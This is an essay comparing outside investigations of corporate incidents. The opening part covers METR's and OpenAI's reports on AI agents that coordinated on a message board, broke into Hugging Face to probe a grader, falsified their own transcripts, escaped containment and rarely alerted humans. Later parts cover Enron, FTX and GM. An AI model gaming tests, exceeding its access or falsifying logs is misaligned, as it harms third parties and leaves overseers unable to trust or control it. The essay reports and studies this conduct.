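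The extra days changed the findings as well as METR's confidence in them. The investigators learned only on the third visit that some agents had successfully falsified small parts of their own transcripts, which became one of the report's three main conclusions. Under the original two-day plan, they would have published without that conclusion. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the work, and METR thanked it for doing so. But METR had no right to the second or third visit. If OpenAI had refused, METR could only have published a weaker report with more caveats.

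### What METR had asked for the day before

On July 28, the day before it reached agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate serious misbehaviour by AI agents (summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). METR wanted AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations into the worst ones. It had documented 44 incidents at major developers in an earlier report, so it did not regard the Hugging Face attack as a one-off.

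The proposal had two parts. The first was to establish what the agents did, what reasoning accompanied it, and whether they might do something worse in other circumstances. The second was to trace the root cause of the behaviour to particular parts of the model's training and judge whether the developer's fixes would address it. The agreement with OpenAI covered most of the first part and none of the second.

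| METR's proposal in July | The terms in August |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model |
| Read complete transcripts or reconstruct the test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, after three visits |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers, in some depth |
| Search training data for similar behaviour | Training causes out of scope |
| Establish whether the agents would do worse in other circumstances | Out of scope |
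| Judge whether the planned fixes would work | Out of scope |

METR also agreed not to examine whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how far the agents had compromised other systems, or how well OpenAI had run its own investigation. The agents' earlier misbehaviour during training and their later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure were out of scope.

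Lack of access to the main model was probably the most serious limit on the evidence. METR estimated that this unreleased research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved in the attack. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. OpenAI had a respectable reason for restricting access. It had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, and it told METR that its own researchers could not use it either.

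Still, investigators cannot answer some important questions from transcripts alone. An investigator with access to the model could, for example, have given it only solvable tasks to see whether it still tried to break out, or removed the message board to see what a lone agent did. Without such experiments, METR could describe the reasoning agents wrote down before they joined the attack, but could not test which conditions had led them to join.

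METR had acknowledged in July that a full investigation might take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner. Its August report was of the narrower kind, published five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the incident, while the company's own inquiry was still developing. However, no term described in the report required OpenAI to allow a fuller investigation afterwards.

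### What each report disclosed

OpenAI's own 37-page technical report covers a longer period, from the first signs of trouble in the spring to the shutdown of the models in late July. METR wrote about the agents and OpenAI wrote mostly about its systems, so the two documents overlap less than one might expect.

METR described how the agents acted as a group in much more detail than OpenAI's report did. It counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, which together sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and estimated that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, but very few held back for that reason. METR also searched the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. These findings are valuable for judging how such models may behave elsewhere.

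OpenAI itself, however, disclosed the facts that reflect worst on its management. The company reported that an internal team had noticed agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access around May 26. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in the same cybersecurity test that later led to the attack. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On July 5, after a system outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, the day before the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in began.

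OpenAI admitted that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". A company has little reason to invent embarrassing facts, so these are probably true. It is less clear that OpenAI's account is complete. OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board in early July, but did not say who had known about it or why the information had not reached them. It said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Some of these events fell within the period METR examined, but METR could not pursue them because it had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or investigation.

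OpenAI was also the only source on training. Its researchers reviewed the main model's training records and found that training had sometimes rewarded it for getting around the limits of a task. Attempts to probe out-of-bounds systems became more common over one of the training runs. This was the closest the company came to a root cause, and METR had wanted outsiders to check this kind of claim by searching the training data themselves. More reassuringly, OpenAI reported that its current monitoring would have caught the activity more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, and that the instructions and software it uses in its products made such behaviour over 100 times rarer in some experiments. These claims may well be right, but they too come only from OpenAI.

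On the same day, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also pointed out that OpenAI had not published the exact prompt its researchers gave the agents. OpenAI did not respond when she asked about it. She found OpenAI's report notably less technical than the one Hugging Face had released in July, which included code and evidence from the company's own systems. OpenAI even left out the examples of agents' messages that its staff had shown at a security conference earlier in August.

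### Where the two reports disagree

OpenAI and METR gave different accounts of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to find or steal the test's solutions. METR said the agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked, so they could make those answers look legitimate.

METR's evidence for this is suggestive but imperfect. It had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. The model found an interest in the scoring system in 97 of them and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. When made to pick one main motive, it chose the scoring system for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR cautioned that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it had not had time to check the classifications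 carefully. OpenAI's account may therefore be a simplification rather than an error. The difference still matters for prevention, because hiding the solutions better would do little to stop an agent that already has the answer.

A second disagreement concerns the reliability of the evidence. METR found clear signs of falsified entries in at least 96 of its transcripts, about 7% of the total, and believed it had missed some. Those it found were all small tests and easy to spot. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if OpenAI meant a different set of logs, but they are hard to reconcile for a reader who wants to know whether an AI developer can rely on its records after an incident.

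An exchange of drafts might have cleared up both points. OpenAI saw several versions of METR's report and used METR's work in its own analysis. METR had no mandate to confirm anything in OpenAI's report and did not see it before publication, so it could not respond to the company's findings.

### CrowdStrike's part

OpenAI described CrowdStrike's role in two ways. In its introduction, it said it had engaged outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, to validate key findings and help identify improvements. Later it listed CrowdStrike among the experts "retained to assist counsel", meaning OpenAI's outside lawyers.

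The first description is meant to reassure the reader, and CrowdStrike has the skills to check how an intruder moved through a network. But OpenAI did not say which findings CrowdStrike validated, what evidence it used or whether it disagreed with anything. The second description suggests a reason for these omissions, since having the experts work under its lawyers strengthens OpenAI's claim that their work is legally privileged.

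CrowdStrike's involvement adds less to OpenAI's credibility than METR's does, even though CrowdStrike may have seen more. OpenAI said CrowdStrike had validated findings but published nothing under CrowdStrike's name that outsiders could assess. In *Musk v. Altman*, Musk had objected to similar selective disclosure of WilmerHale's work.

### METR's doubts about its own work

METR devoted several pages to reasons its findings might be wrong, chiefly that humans had read very little of the evidence. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators spot-checked what they could but admitted they often had to defer to the agents' conclusions.

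One of these analysis agents overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR believed that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, and it expected that other errors remained in the report. It also did not have time to read the results of some of its searches properly.

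A more awkward problem was that METR did most of the analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious or deceptive. When METR asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern.

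METR saw no specific sign that the model had deliberately misled it, but said that it would not necessarily have detected this. An obvious remedy for the conflict of interest would have been to use another developer's model, at least to check a sample. That might have been difficult, since it would have meant giving OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor's system. The problem is likely to recur, because human investigators cannot read records of this size unaided.

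METR's conclusions about the number of messages on the board and the broad order of events are safer than its judgements about motive and deception. The first group rests on data that the investigators could count and cross-check, and their reconstructed times held up reasonably well against a sample of exact times from OpenAI. The second depends much more on how the analysis agents interpreted difficult text. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans deserves particular caution, because an analysis agent that read the text too charitably would tend to miss deception.

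METR explained in a footnote that its work depends on good relations with AI companies and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. It acknowledged that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but it stood by its substantive claims.

Law firms that depend on corporate clients face similar pressure and rarely mention it in print. METR had refused a fee, so the pressure came from its need for access. It has worked on risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it can do little of that work without their cooperation. Its motive was also partly public-spirited, because a harsh report might leave the public with no outside report next time. An investigator with good intentions and no financial stake can still have a reason to write more gently.

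The footnote gives no examples, so readers cannot tell which passages METR softened. The report is blunt about the agents. But an investigator who needs OpenAI's goodwill would feel the most pressure when judging the company's decisions, and the agreed scope had already excluded most of those.

### Criticism after publication

On September 9, US senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Sam Altman about the incident. He said a New York Times article of September 3 had reported that OpenAI dictated the terms of the outside audit, provided data on only a single week and limited other access. This is largely consistent with what METR had published a week before the article. The formal period was longer than a week, but almost all the transcripts were from July 7 to 13, and OpenAI had set the dates.

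Blumenthal also raised new evidence from researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website. The posts came from AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had used the site to communicate for weeks. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had learned of this by June and had cut off the agents' access. An agent's description of itself doesn't prove who was running it, but the discovery fits with what several OpenAI staff members had told METR, which was that the models had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May.

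If the posts did come from OpenAI's agents, they show the drawback of METR's narrow scope. Even a perfect account of the week of the attack could have missed them, because METR had agreed not to ask whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern. OpenAI's own report called the incident "an outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of events. But an OpenAI employee, quoted in Blumenthal's letter, had told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". The letter did not name the employee, and the remark is vague about what counts as related. METR was well placed to investigate the claim, but its terms prevented it from doing so.

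The senator asked Altman for answers by September 24. He wanted a list of all incidents in which agents had escaped containment and an explanation of why OpenAI had given METR data for such a limited period. He asked whether the company had refused any of METR's requests and whether the investigators had unrestricted access to the relevant logs for the whole operation. He also asked when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the board-level body that oversees its safety practices, had learned of the breaches.

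According to METR's report, the investigators had limited access. They could not search OpenAI's systems and had no transcripts of the agents' later break-in to the company's own infrastructure. OpenAI did not at first meet METR's broader request of August 3, but it supplied most of a revised version less than two weeks later. Only OpenAI can explain why it chose these limits.

Readers can also check what others say about the published report, which they could not do with WilmerHale's oral briefings. The senator, for example, cited METR for his claim that agents had planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys to protect the wider effort. In the section he cited, METR described agents that gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the others, not agents acting as decoys.

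METR judged the arrangement much more favourably than Blumenthal did, writing that it "sets an excellent precedent" for outside investigation of misaligned AI and stressing the value of bringing researchers in early. This view is reasonable, because OpenAI let outsiders into a live investigation, gave them over a thousand transcripts that it attested were unredacted, answered their questions during a busy period and let them publish unflattering conclusions about its models. If METR had insisted on everything in its July proposal, OpenAI might have refused, and the public would have had only the company's 37 pages.

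The weakness of this argument is that other companies can also treat the precedent as the most they need to offer. Another developer could now offer an outside group two days, seven questions and a right of redaction, and truthfully say that OpenAI did the same in 2026. It would not have to extend the visit if the evidence proved incomplete. Blumenthal concluded that audits should be mandatory and independent, as one of his bills would require. METR's position is easier to defend if voluntary investigations become deeper over time, which depends on how the companies treat the people who make the investigations work.

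### The October dismissals

On October 1, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

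OpenAI said at the time that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. It gave a fuller response on October 9, after they published a letter about their dismissal. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reported that the company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

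The former employees gave three different accounts of what they had been told:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him orally, and not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of the way he had communicated with METR. He replied publicly that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang said that the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting work, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department had not done so.
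- Balesni said he believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

In their October 8 letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, they denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also denied leaking concerns about how hard it was to monitor OpenAI's new Astra model to The Information, a technology news site. They wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it outside the company. They feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access, and said that colleagues had become afraid to speak up.

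These accounts may not contradict each other. An employee whose job legitimately includes dealing with outside investigators can still send them something that company policy forbids, and a company can apply a confidentiality policy strictly to people whose work has become inconvenient. Korbak's statement, if accurate, does conflict with the impression OpenAI gave that the matter was unrelated to METR. But he said there was no written record of the conversation he described, and OpenAI's denial was about safety concerns and speaking out, which is not quite the same as denying a connection to METR.

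By the time of these reports, OpenAI had not disclosed which rules the three researchers had broken, what information was involved or who had received it. The researchers had not shown that they were dismissed because of safety disagreements. The most useful evidence would be the messages between Korbak and METR, read alongside the policy in force when he sent them. Without that evidence, outsiders cannot decide the matter, and the public is again being asked to accept the result of a company's unpublished investigation into its own conduct as an employer.

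The dispute does not undermine METR's August findings, since the dismissals came more than a month after publication. It could affect the next investigation, whoever is right. METR relied on nine OpenAI researchers to explain how the company had assembled its data, and on staff willing to find more of it. Such employees have to decide quickly what an outsider may see, often before the company has settled the question itself. If they can be dismissed for a wrong decision, and their colleagues do not know what that decision was, the safest course is to share as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce that risk without revealing secrets by publishing its rules for employees who work with outside investigators.

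On October 23, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) still described the same standoff. The company cited violations of its information rules, and the researchers replied that working with outside safety groups had been part of their jobs.

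## Enron: three investigations of one company, 2001–2003

No investigator with wider powers has published an account of the events that WilmerHale and METR examined at OpenAI, so it is hard to tell what they missed because of the limits on their work. Investigations with narrower and wider powers can be compared in the case of Enron, a Houston energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001. In a little over two years, the company's regular law firm, a committee of its board and a court-appointed examiner all investigated many of the same dealings.

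Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran two investment partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, that did business with Enron. The partnerships supplied outside money for "special purpose entities", separate companies that Enron could leave out of its accounts if an independent owner controlled them and invested at-risk money equal to at least 3% of their assets. Four of these entities, the Raptors, promised to pay Enron if some of its investments lost value. Enron recorded gains on those promises, and the gains offset its losses. But the Raptors relied mainly on Enron's own stock to pay, so Enron was insuring itself. In the second half of 2000, the Raptors accounted for $532 million of the $650 million in pre-tax earnings that Enron reported.

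### The review by Vinson & Elkins

Enron's chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, unexpectedly resigned in mid-August 2001. Just afterwards, an accountant named Sherron Watkins sent an anonymous letter to the chairman, Kenneth Lay. She questioned the accounting for the Raptors and feared that Enron would "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". Lay gave the letter to the general counsel, James Derrick, and they decided to hire an outside law firm.

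They chose Vinson & Elkins, where Derrick had once been a partner. Enron had paid the firm $42.8 million in 2000, and the firm worked on about 66 special-purpose-entity transactions between 1997 and the bankruptcy, according to the *Final Report of Neal Batson, Court-Appointed Examiner* (2003). Derrick later said that he and Lay had recognised the drawback but wanted a quick, preliminary review by lawyers who knew the subject. Watkins, who had by then identified herself, objected to the choice when she met Lay on August 22. She had written "Can't use V&E due to conflict", in a passage quoted by AccessWDUN. The firm began work a day or two after the meeting.

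The firm described its terms in its final letter to Derrick, which Baird and Picker (2002) reproduce in *Class 4*, a set of law school readings. Derrick and the firm had agreed that the review would not involve "second guessing of the accounting advice and treatment" from Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, or a detailed analysis of every transaction. The lawyers would decide only whether Watkins had raised new facts that called for a broader investigation. This was a poor test, because Andersen and Enron's senior officers already knew much of what Watkins was complaining about, so even alarming facts might not count as new.

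The lawyers interviewed eight Enron officers, including Fastow, as well as two Andersen partners and Watkins. They did not interview any former employees or any outside investors in LJM. They chose which documents to read, but got them mainly from the general counsel of Fastow's finance group.

One allegation shows how little such a review could establish. Watkins had heard that Skilling and Fastow had a handshake agreement that LJM would never lose money on its deals with Enron. Andersen told the lawyers that such an agreement would affect the accounting. The lawyers asked Fastow, who denied it, and Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, who said he knew of none. Watkins admitted that she was repeating a rumour. The lawyers treated the allegation as having no solid basis, though they expected Andersen to want further assurance.

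On October 15, Vinson & Elkins advised that the facts did not warrant a wider investigation by independent lawyers and auditors. But it warned that the "bad cosmetics" of the LJM and Raptor deals created a serious risk of bad publicity and lawsuits. The next day, Enron announced a $544 million charge against earnings from winding up the Raptors and disclosed a $1.2 billion reduction in shareholders' equity.

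### The Powers committee

Enron's board set up a special committee on October 28, after the SEC began asking about Fastow's partnerships. William Powers, dean of the University of Texas law school, joined the board to chair the committee. Raymond Troubh, another new director, joined him on it, and two existing directors stepped down from it to give the newcomers a majority. The third member, Herbert Winokur, had chaired the board's finance committee when it approved some of the transactions.

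The members disclosed their conflicts and divided the work accordingly. Winokur took no part in judging the board, and Powers took no part in judging Vinson & Elkins because the firm was a major donor to his law school. The committee hired Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering, a predecessor of WilmerHale, and disclosed that it had represented Enron in two unrelated matters. Wilmer brought in accountants from Deloitte & Touche, which gave the committee the independent accounting advice that Vinson & Elkins had agreed to do without.

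The lawyers reviewed more than 430,000 pages and interviewed more than 65 people in about three months. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), dated February 1, runs to some 200 pages. The committee concluded that the hedging transactions had inflated Enron's reported earnings by almost $1 billion between mid-2000 and September 2001, and that Fastow had made at least $30 million from the partnerships. One investment of $25,000 had brought him $4.5 million in about two months. The committee also found evidence that Enron had promised in advance to protect LJM against loss in three asset sales, but said there might be innocent explanations for some of Enron's later repurchases.

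Powers and Troubh wrote that the board had failed in its oversight duties and that its decision to let Fastow run the partnerships was "fundamentally flawed". A committee created by a board can evidently criticise that board severely, at least when most of the committee's members are newcomers and the company has already collapsed.

The committee also described the limits of its investigation. Its mandate covered only transactions with partnerships run by Fastow and other employees, and it had not investigated why Enron went bankrupt. It could not compel anyone to cooperate. Fastow and two of his close colleagues, Michael Kopper and Ben Glisan, refused to answer most or all of its questions. Andersen showed it some working papers but would not let it interview knowledgeable staff. The committee also had little or no access to emails that Enron was still recovering from archive tapes.

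In 1997, Enron kept a partnership called Chewco off its books even though Chewco plainly lacked the required outside investment. The mistake inflated Enron's profits for years. Employees may have been careless, or they may have put their own interests first. The committee wrote, "We do not know why this happened", because several of the people who could have explained it would not talk.

### Was the first review only unlucky?

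The committee had not been asked to investigate the Vinson & Elkins review, but its report included a short account of it. The committee judged the review's result "largely predetermined by the scope and nature of the investigation". Its own members had found the worst problems in the Raptors only by examining the transactions in detail and consulting accountants. Enron had ruled out both steps for Vinson & Elkins, and the firm had accepted those limits.

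This comparison may be unfair to the firm. Its lawyers finished their work before Enron had restated any accounts, while Andersen was still defending the accounting. The Powers committee started after the SEC had opened an inquiry and Enron had replaced Fastow. The committee acknowledged that it was judging with hindsight and that Watkins had got some of the facts wrong. Max Hendrick, one of the partners who conducted the firm's review, testified at Lay and Skilling's criminal trial in 2006 that he had not been prepared to sacrifice 30 years of professional integrity for a whitewash, according to the Herald-Standard.

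The defects in the terms of the lawyers' investigation were already visible in August 2001. Lay and Derrick knew about the firm's conflict of interest, and Watkins had proposed independent lawyers and auditors. The lawyers do have a good defence against the charge that they should have foreseen the bankruptcy, because it is easier to see in hindsight, and nothing here proves that they were dishonest.

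The lawyers had also come across the Raptors' main weakness. They noted that Enron was recognising earnings on these deals when critics could argue that there was no true "third party" involved, but they listed this under "Potential Bad Cosmetics". Fastow and Causey had told them that LJM had already recovered at least its whole initial investment from each Raptor. The lawyers recorded that Andersen was "comfortable", but an independent accountant might well have asked whether LJM still had anything at risk, as the accounting rules required.

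Before a congressional hearing in March 2002, the Los Angeles Times' *Vinson & Elkins' Turn in the Enron Spotlight* quoted the complaint that Powers's committee had discovered things the firm was "either unable or unwilling or not directed to discover". The agreed terms best support the last explanation. The firm could still have told Enron that its review was too limited to rule out serious problems, but it advised against the independent investigation that might have found them.

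### What a court-appointed examiner can do

A company in Chapter 11 bankruptcy usually continues to run its own affairs while it reorganises. Its managers, or replacements they chose, may therefore be in charge of investigating what went wrong. Section 1104(c) of the US Bankruptcy Code provides for an outsider to do it instead:

1. A creditor, a shareholder or another party with a stake in the case can ask for an examiner. So can the US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies.
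2. The court must order an appointment if it would serve the interests of creditors, shareholders and the estate, or if the company's fixed unsecured debts exceed $5 million. That total excludes debts for goods, services and taxes, and debts to insiders.
3. The US Trustee chooses the examiner and the court approves the choice. The examiner must be "disinterested", which excludes creditors, shareholders, insiders and anyone who has worked for the company in the previous two years.
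4. The court sets the scope, length and cost of the investigation. The bankrupt company's estate pays, as Mintz (2024) explains, which can leave less for creditors.
5. The examiner must file a statement of the investigation with the court. It has to include any facts found about fraud, dishonesty, incompetence or mismanagement, and any legal claims the company might bring. The filing is public.

The company therefore pays for the investigation, as it would for one it commissioned, but does not choose the investigator, write the questions or decide whether to publish the findings. The court could still set a narrow scope.

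The court ordered an examination of Enron in April 2002 and in May approved Neal Batson, a partner at the law firm Alston & Bird, as examiner. It authorised him to investigate Enron's special purpose entities and the individuals, institutions and professionals involved in them. His mandate was much broader than the Powers committee's, but it did not cover the banks' other dealings with Enron.

Batson could issue subpoenas and take sworn statements. Those who gave his team sworn statements included Debra Cash, an Andersen partner whom Vinson & Elkins had interviewed in 2001. But Skilling invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself, and Lay gave only a one-day interview that was not under oath. Batson partly made up for this with testimony Skilling had given elsewhere and both men's interviews with the Powers committee.

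### What Batson added

Batson filed four reports between September 2002 and November 2003, totalling 4,500 pages according to the ABA Journal's *The National Pulse*. He concluded that six accounting techniques had produced nearly all of the $979 million net income Enron reported for 2000 and had kept about $8.6 billion of debt off its balance sheet.

Some of the largest distortions were outside the Powers committee's scope because they did not depend on partnerships run by Enron employees. In "prepay" transactions, for example, Enron presented borrowed money as cash generated by its operations. Batson found that these transactions accounted for all $1.2 billion of the operating cash flow Enron reported in 1999 and $1.5 billion of the $4.8 billion it reported in 2000.

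Batson also learned much more about Andersen. In an internal email from May 1999, an Andersen accountant asked why any director "in his or her right mind" would approve a partnership managed by Enron's chief financial officer. In February 2001, Andersen staff prepared a slide stating that Enron's accounting often required "extreme" judgements. When they presented it to Enron's audit committee a week later, the word had become "significant", although notes suggest that the Andersen partner may have said "extreme" aloud. That same year, Vinson & Elkins relied on Andersen's assurances without seeking a second opinion.

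Batson asked whether there was enough evidence for a judge or jury to find someone liable, even if there was also evidence on the other side, but he did not decide liability himself. By that standard, he found possible claims against four senior officers for knowingly causing Enron to publish misleading accounts. Three of them, Fastow, Causey and the former treasurer Jeffrey McMahon, were among the eight officers Vinson & Elkins had interviewed.

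He also found that several transactions, including the Raptors, gave rise to possible claims against Vinson & Elkins for malpractice or for helping Enron's officers breach their duties. The firm's lawyers would therefore have been building a case against their own firm if they had criticised the Raptors in 2001. This conflict was a strong reason to have chosen someone else, although it does not show that the lawyers' judgement was affected.

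Several banks faced possible legal claims for assisting Enron's officers. In his third report, Batson concluded that a court could move more than $5 billion of the banks' own claims against Enron behind those of other creditors, and in the fourth he identified another $1 billion. These findings had direct financial value to the other creditors, which helps justify the expense of a long examination.

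Batson was in one respect milder on the outside directors than Powers and Troubh were. He found too little evidence that they had abandoned their duty to monitor the company, although some might be liable for approving particular hedges. The findings differ largely because Batson was assessing whether the directors could be held legally liable, not how well the board had done its job, as Powers and Troubh were.

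### FTX and the right to a second investigation

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, handed control to John Ray, a bankruptcy specialist. The collapse was investigated by Ray's main law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, which had advised FTX before the bankruptcy. The US Trustee asked for an examiner in December.

FTX and the official committee of unsecured creditors opposed the request. They argued that an examiner would duplicate, at the creditors' expense, work already under way and might endanger the security of cryptocurrency codes. The bankruptcy judge agreed. He considered Ray completely independent of the founders and read the words "as is appropriate" in section 1104(c) as letting him choose whether to appoint an examiner.

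The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, reversed that decision on January 19, 2024. Judge Restrepo held in *In re FTX Trading Ltd* (2024) that "shall" requires the judge to order an examiner once someone requests one and the debts exceed $5 million. The phrase "as is appropriate" lets the judge shape the investigation but not refuse it. Even a single creditor can therefore insist on an examiner in a large case, although the FTX creditors' committee did not want one.

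The court also explained why the existing investigations were no substitute for an examiner. An examiner must be disinterested, which the court called "particularly salient" given the repeated questions about the company's lawyers. An examiner must also report publicly, while neither the company nor a creditors' committee has that duty. The court thought the public also had an interest in learning how FTX had used its own tokens to inflate its value, since other cryptocurrency companies might carry similar risks.

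The case then returned to the judge who had refused the request. In March 2024, he approved Robert Cleary, a former federal prosecutor, as examiner and told him mainly to summarise other people's investigations and recommend any further ones. Cleary (2024) explained in *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* that he therefore generally did not interview witnesses to the events or reread documents that others had already reviewed. The company's lawyers gave him briefings, investigative memos and nearly everything else he asked for.

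Cleary also had to assess whether the judge had been right to let FTX employ Sullivan & Cromwell, and he found no error. The court had not seen some relevant facts, but none that he had seen suggested a disqualifying conflict. He recommended examining two of them further: the firm's work for Bankman-Fried on a purchase of shares in the trading company Robinhood, and FTX's sale of a derivatives exchange called LedgerX. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Bankruptcy Examiner Recommends Probe of LedgerX Sale* (2024), he advised that Sullivan & Cromwell should take no part in the LedgerX inquiry because it had worked on FTX's purchase of that business.

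The court let Cleary do the further work himself. In September 2024, he reported that Sullivan & Cromwell had not ignored "red flags" about FTX while advising Bankman-Fried, according to The Block's *Examiner finds Sullivan & Cromwell didn't ignore 'red flags'* (2024).

This outcome is reassuring about the firm, but the May findings deserve less weight than Batson's. Cleary relied heavily on accounts from lawyers who worked for FTX or its creditors, and he was reviewing a ruling by the judge who had approved his appointment and set his scope. There is no sign that this influenced him. Still, the Third Circuit could guarantee the appointment of an examiner but not a fresh investigation of the collapse.

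### A remedy that comes after the collapse

When Watkins wrote to Lay in August 2001, nobody could have asked for an examiner, because Section 1104(c) applies only in Chapter 11 cases and Enron was not yet bankrupt. Even in Chapter 11 cases, requests are uncommon. The government told the Third Circuit that the US Trustee had made fewer than ten in the 2022 fiscal year.

A bankruptcy examiner could not investigate a solvent AI developer, however much harm its systems had done. If a developer did go bankrupt, an examiner could probably obtain its records and question its staff under oath. But the statute directs examiners towards mismanagement, misconduct and claims that could recover money for the estate. An examiner could explain why a model had behaved as it did only if the court wrote the scope carefully and paid for the right experts.

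## General Motors, Volkswagen and Credit Suisse: reports published and reports withheld

Anton Valukas was the court-appointed examiner in the bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers. In March 2014 General Motors (GM) hired him and his law firm, Jenner & Block, to find out why the company had taken more than a decade to recall cars with a dangerous ignition switch. Valukas (2014), in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, told US senators that he had approached the two jobs in much the same way, though he did the GM work much faster.

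General Motors published Anton Valukas's 2014 report on its faulty ignition switches. Volkswagen hired the law firm Jones Day in 2015 to investigate its rigged diesel engines and never published a report. The Swiss bank Credit Suisse commissioned two inquiries in 2021, published one and withheld the other. Public authorities also investigated all these events, so outsiders can compare what the companies disclosed with what the authorities found.

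### General Motors: a defect filed as an annoyance

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other models turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the key from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014 and soon linked 13 deaths to the fault.

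In seventy days, Valukas's team collected more than 41 million documents and conducted over 350 interviews with 230 witnesses. They traced the problem to one engineer, Raymond DeGiorgio, who had approved the switch in 2002 although he knew that it fell well below GM's specification. GM's other engineers soon learned that the cars could stall. In 2004 a Cobalt stalled on the company's test track when the driver's knee grazed the key fob, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). But the engineers reasoned that a driver could still steer a stalled car, and they did not realise that the airbags would fail too, so they classed the fault as an inconvenience to customers.

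That classification shaped the company's response for years. Committees debated whether each possible repair was worth its cost, as they would for a minor annoyance. In February 2005, GM told dealers, but not customers, that drivers could turn off the ignition by accident and should take unnecessary items off their key chains. The next month, engineers presented a committee with two "Best Solutions", neither of which involved improving the switch.

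GM's staff also failed to pass on what they knew. In 2006 DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch without giving it a new part number. Colleagues who later investigated the airbag failures could not understand why the accident data changed so sharply with the 2008 model year. They asked DeGiorgio whether he had changed the switch, and he said he had not. Outsiders connected the switch with the airbags as early as 2007, including a state trooper whose crash report sat in GM's legal files for about six years. In 2013 an expert working for the family of Brooke Melton, who had died in a Cobalt, took two switches apart and found the difference, but GM took another ten months to order the recall.

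NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) quotes Valukas as writing that the switch had passed through "an astonishing number of committees". He wrote that he could not identify any decision-maker. When his team asked who had closed an inquiry into the stalling in 2005, they found no notes of the meeting, and everyone who had attended named somebody else. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, told him about the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan and nobody intends to carry it out.

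This account comes close to identifying a root cause. It explains how a company full of capable engineers could misunderstand its own car, and it gives GM specific things to change. It also embarrassed GM, which is some evidence that the lawyers did not write it to please their client.

### Whom the report cleared

GM released the report on June 5, 2014. The company's announcement, *GM Receives Extremely ‘Thorough,’ ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Valukas Report* (2014), listed among its main points that 15 employees had left, that GM had disciplined five more, and that the report revealed "no conspiracy or cover-up". Valukas had found that Barra, the general counsel Michael Millikin and other senior leaders had not known about the defect. NAFUSA, an association of former US attorneys, described the report as clearing Barra and Millikin.

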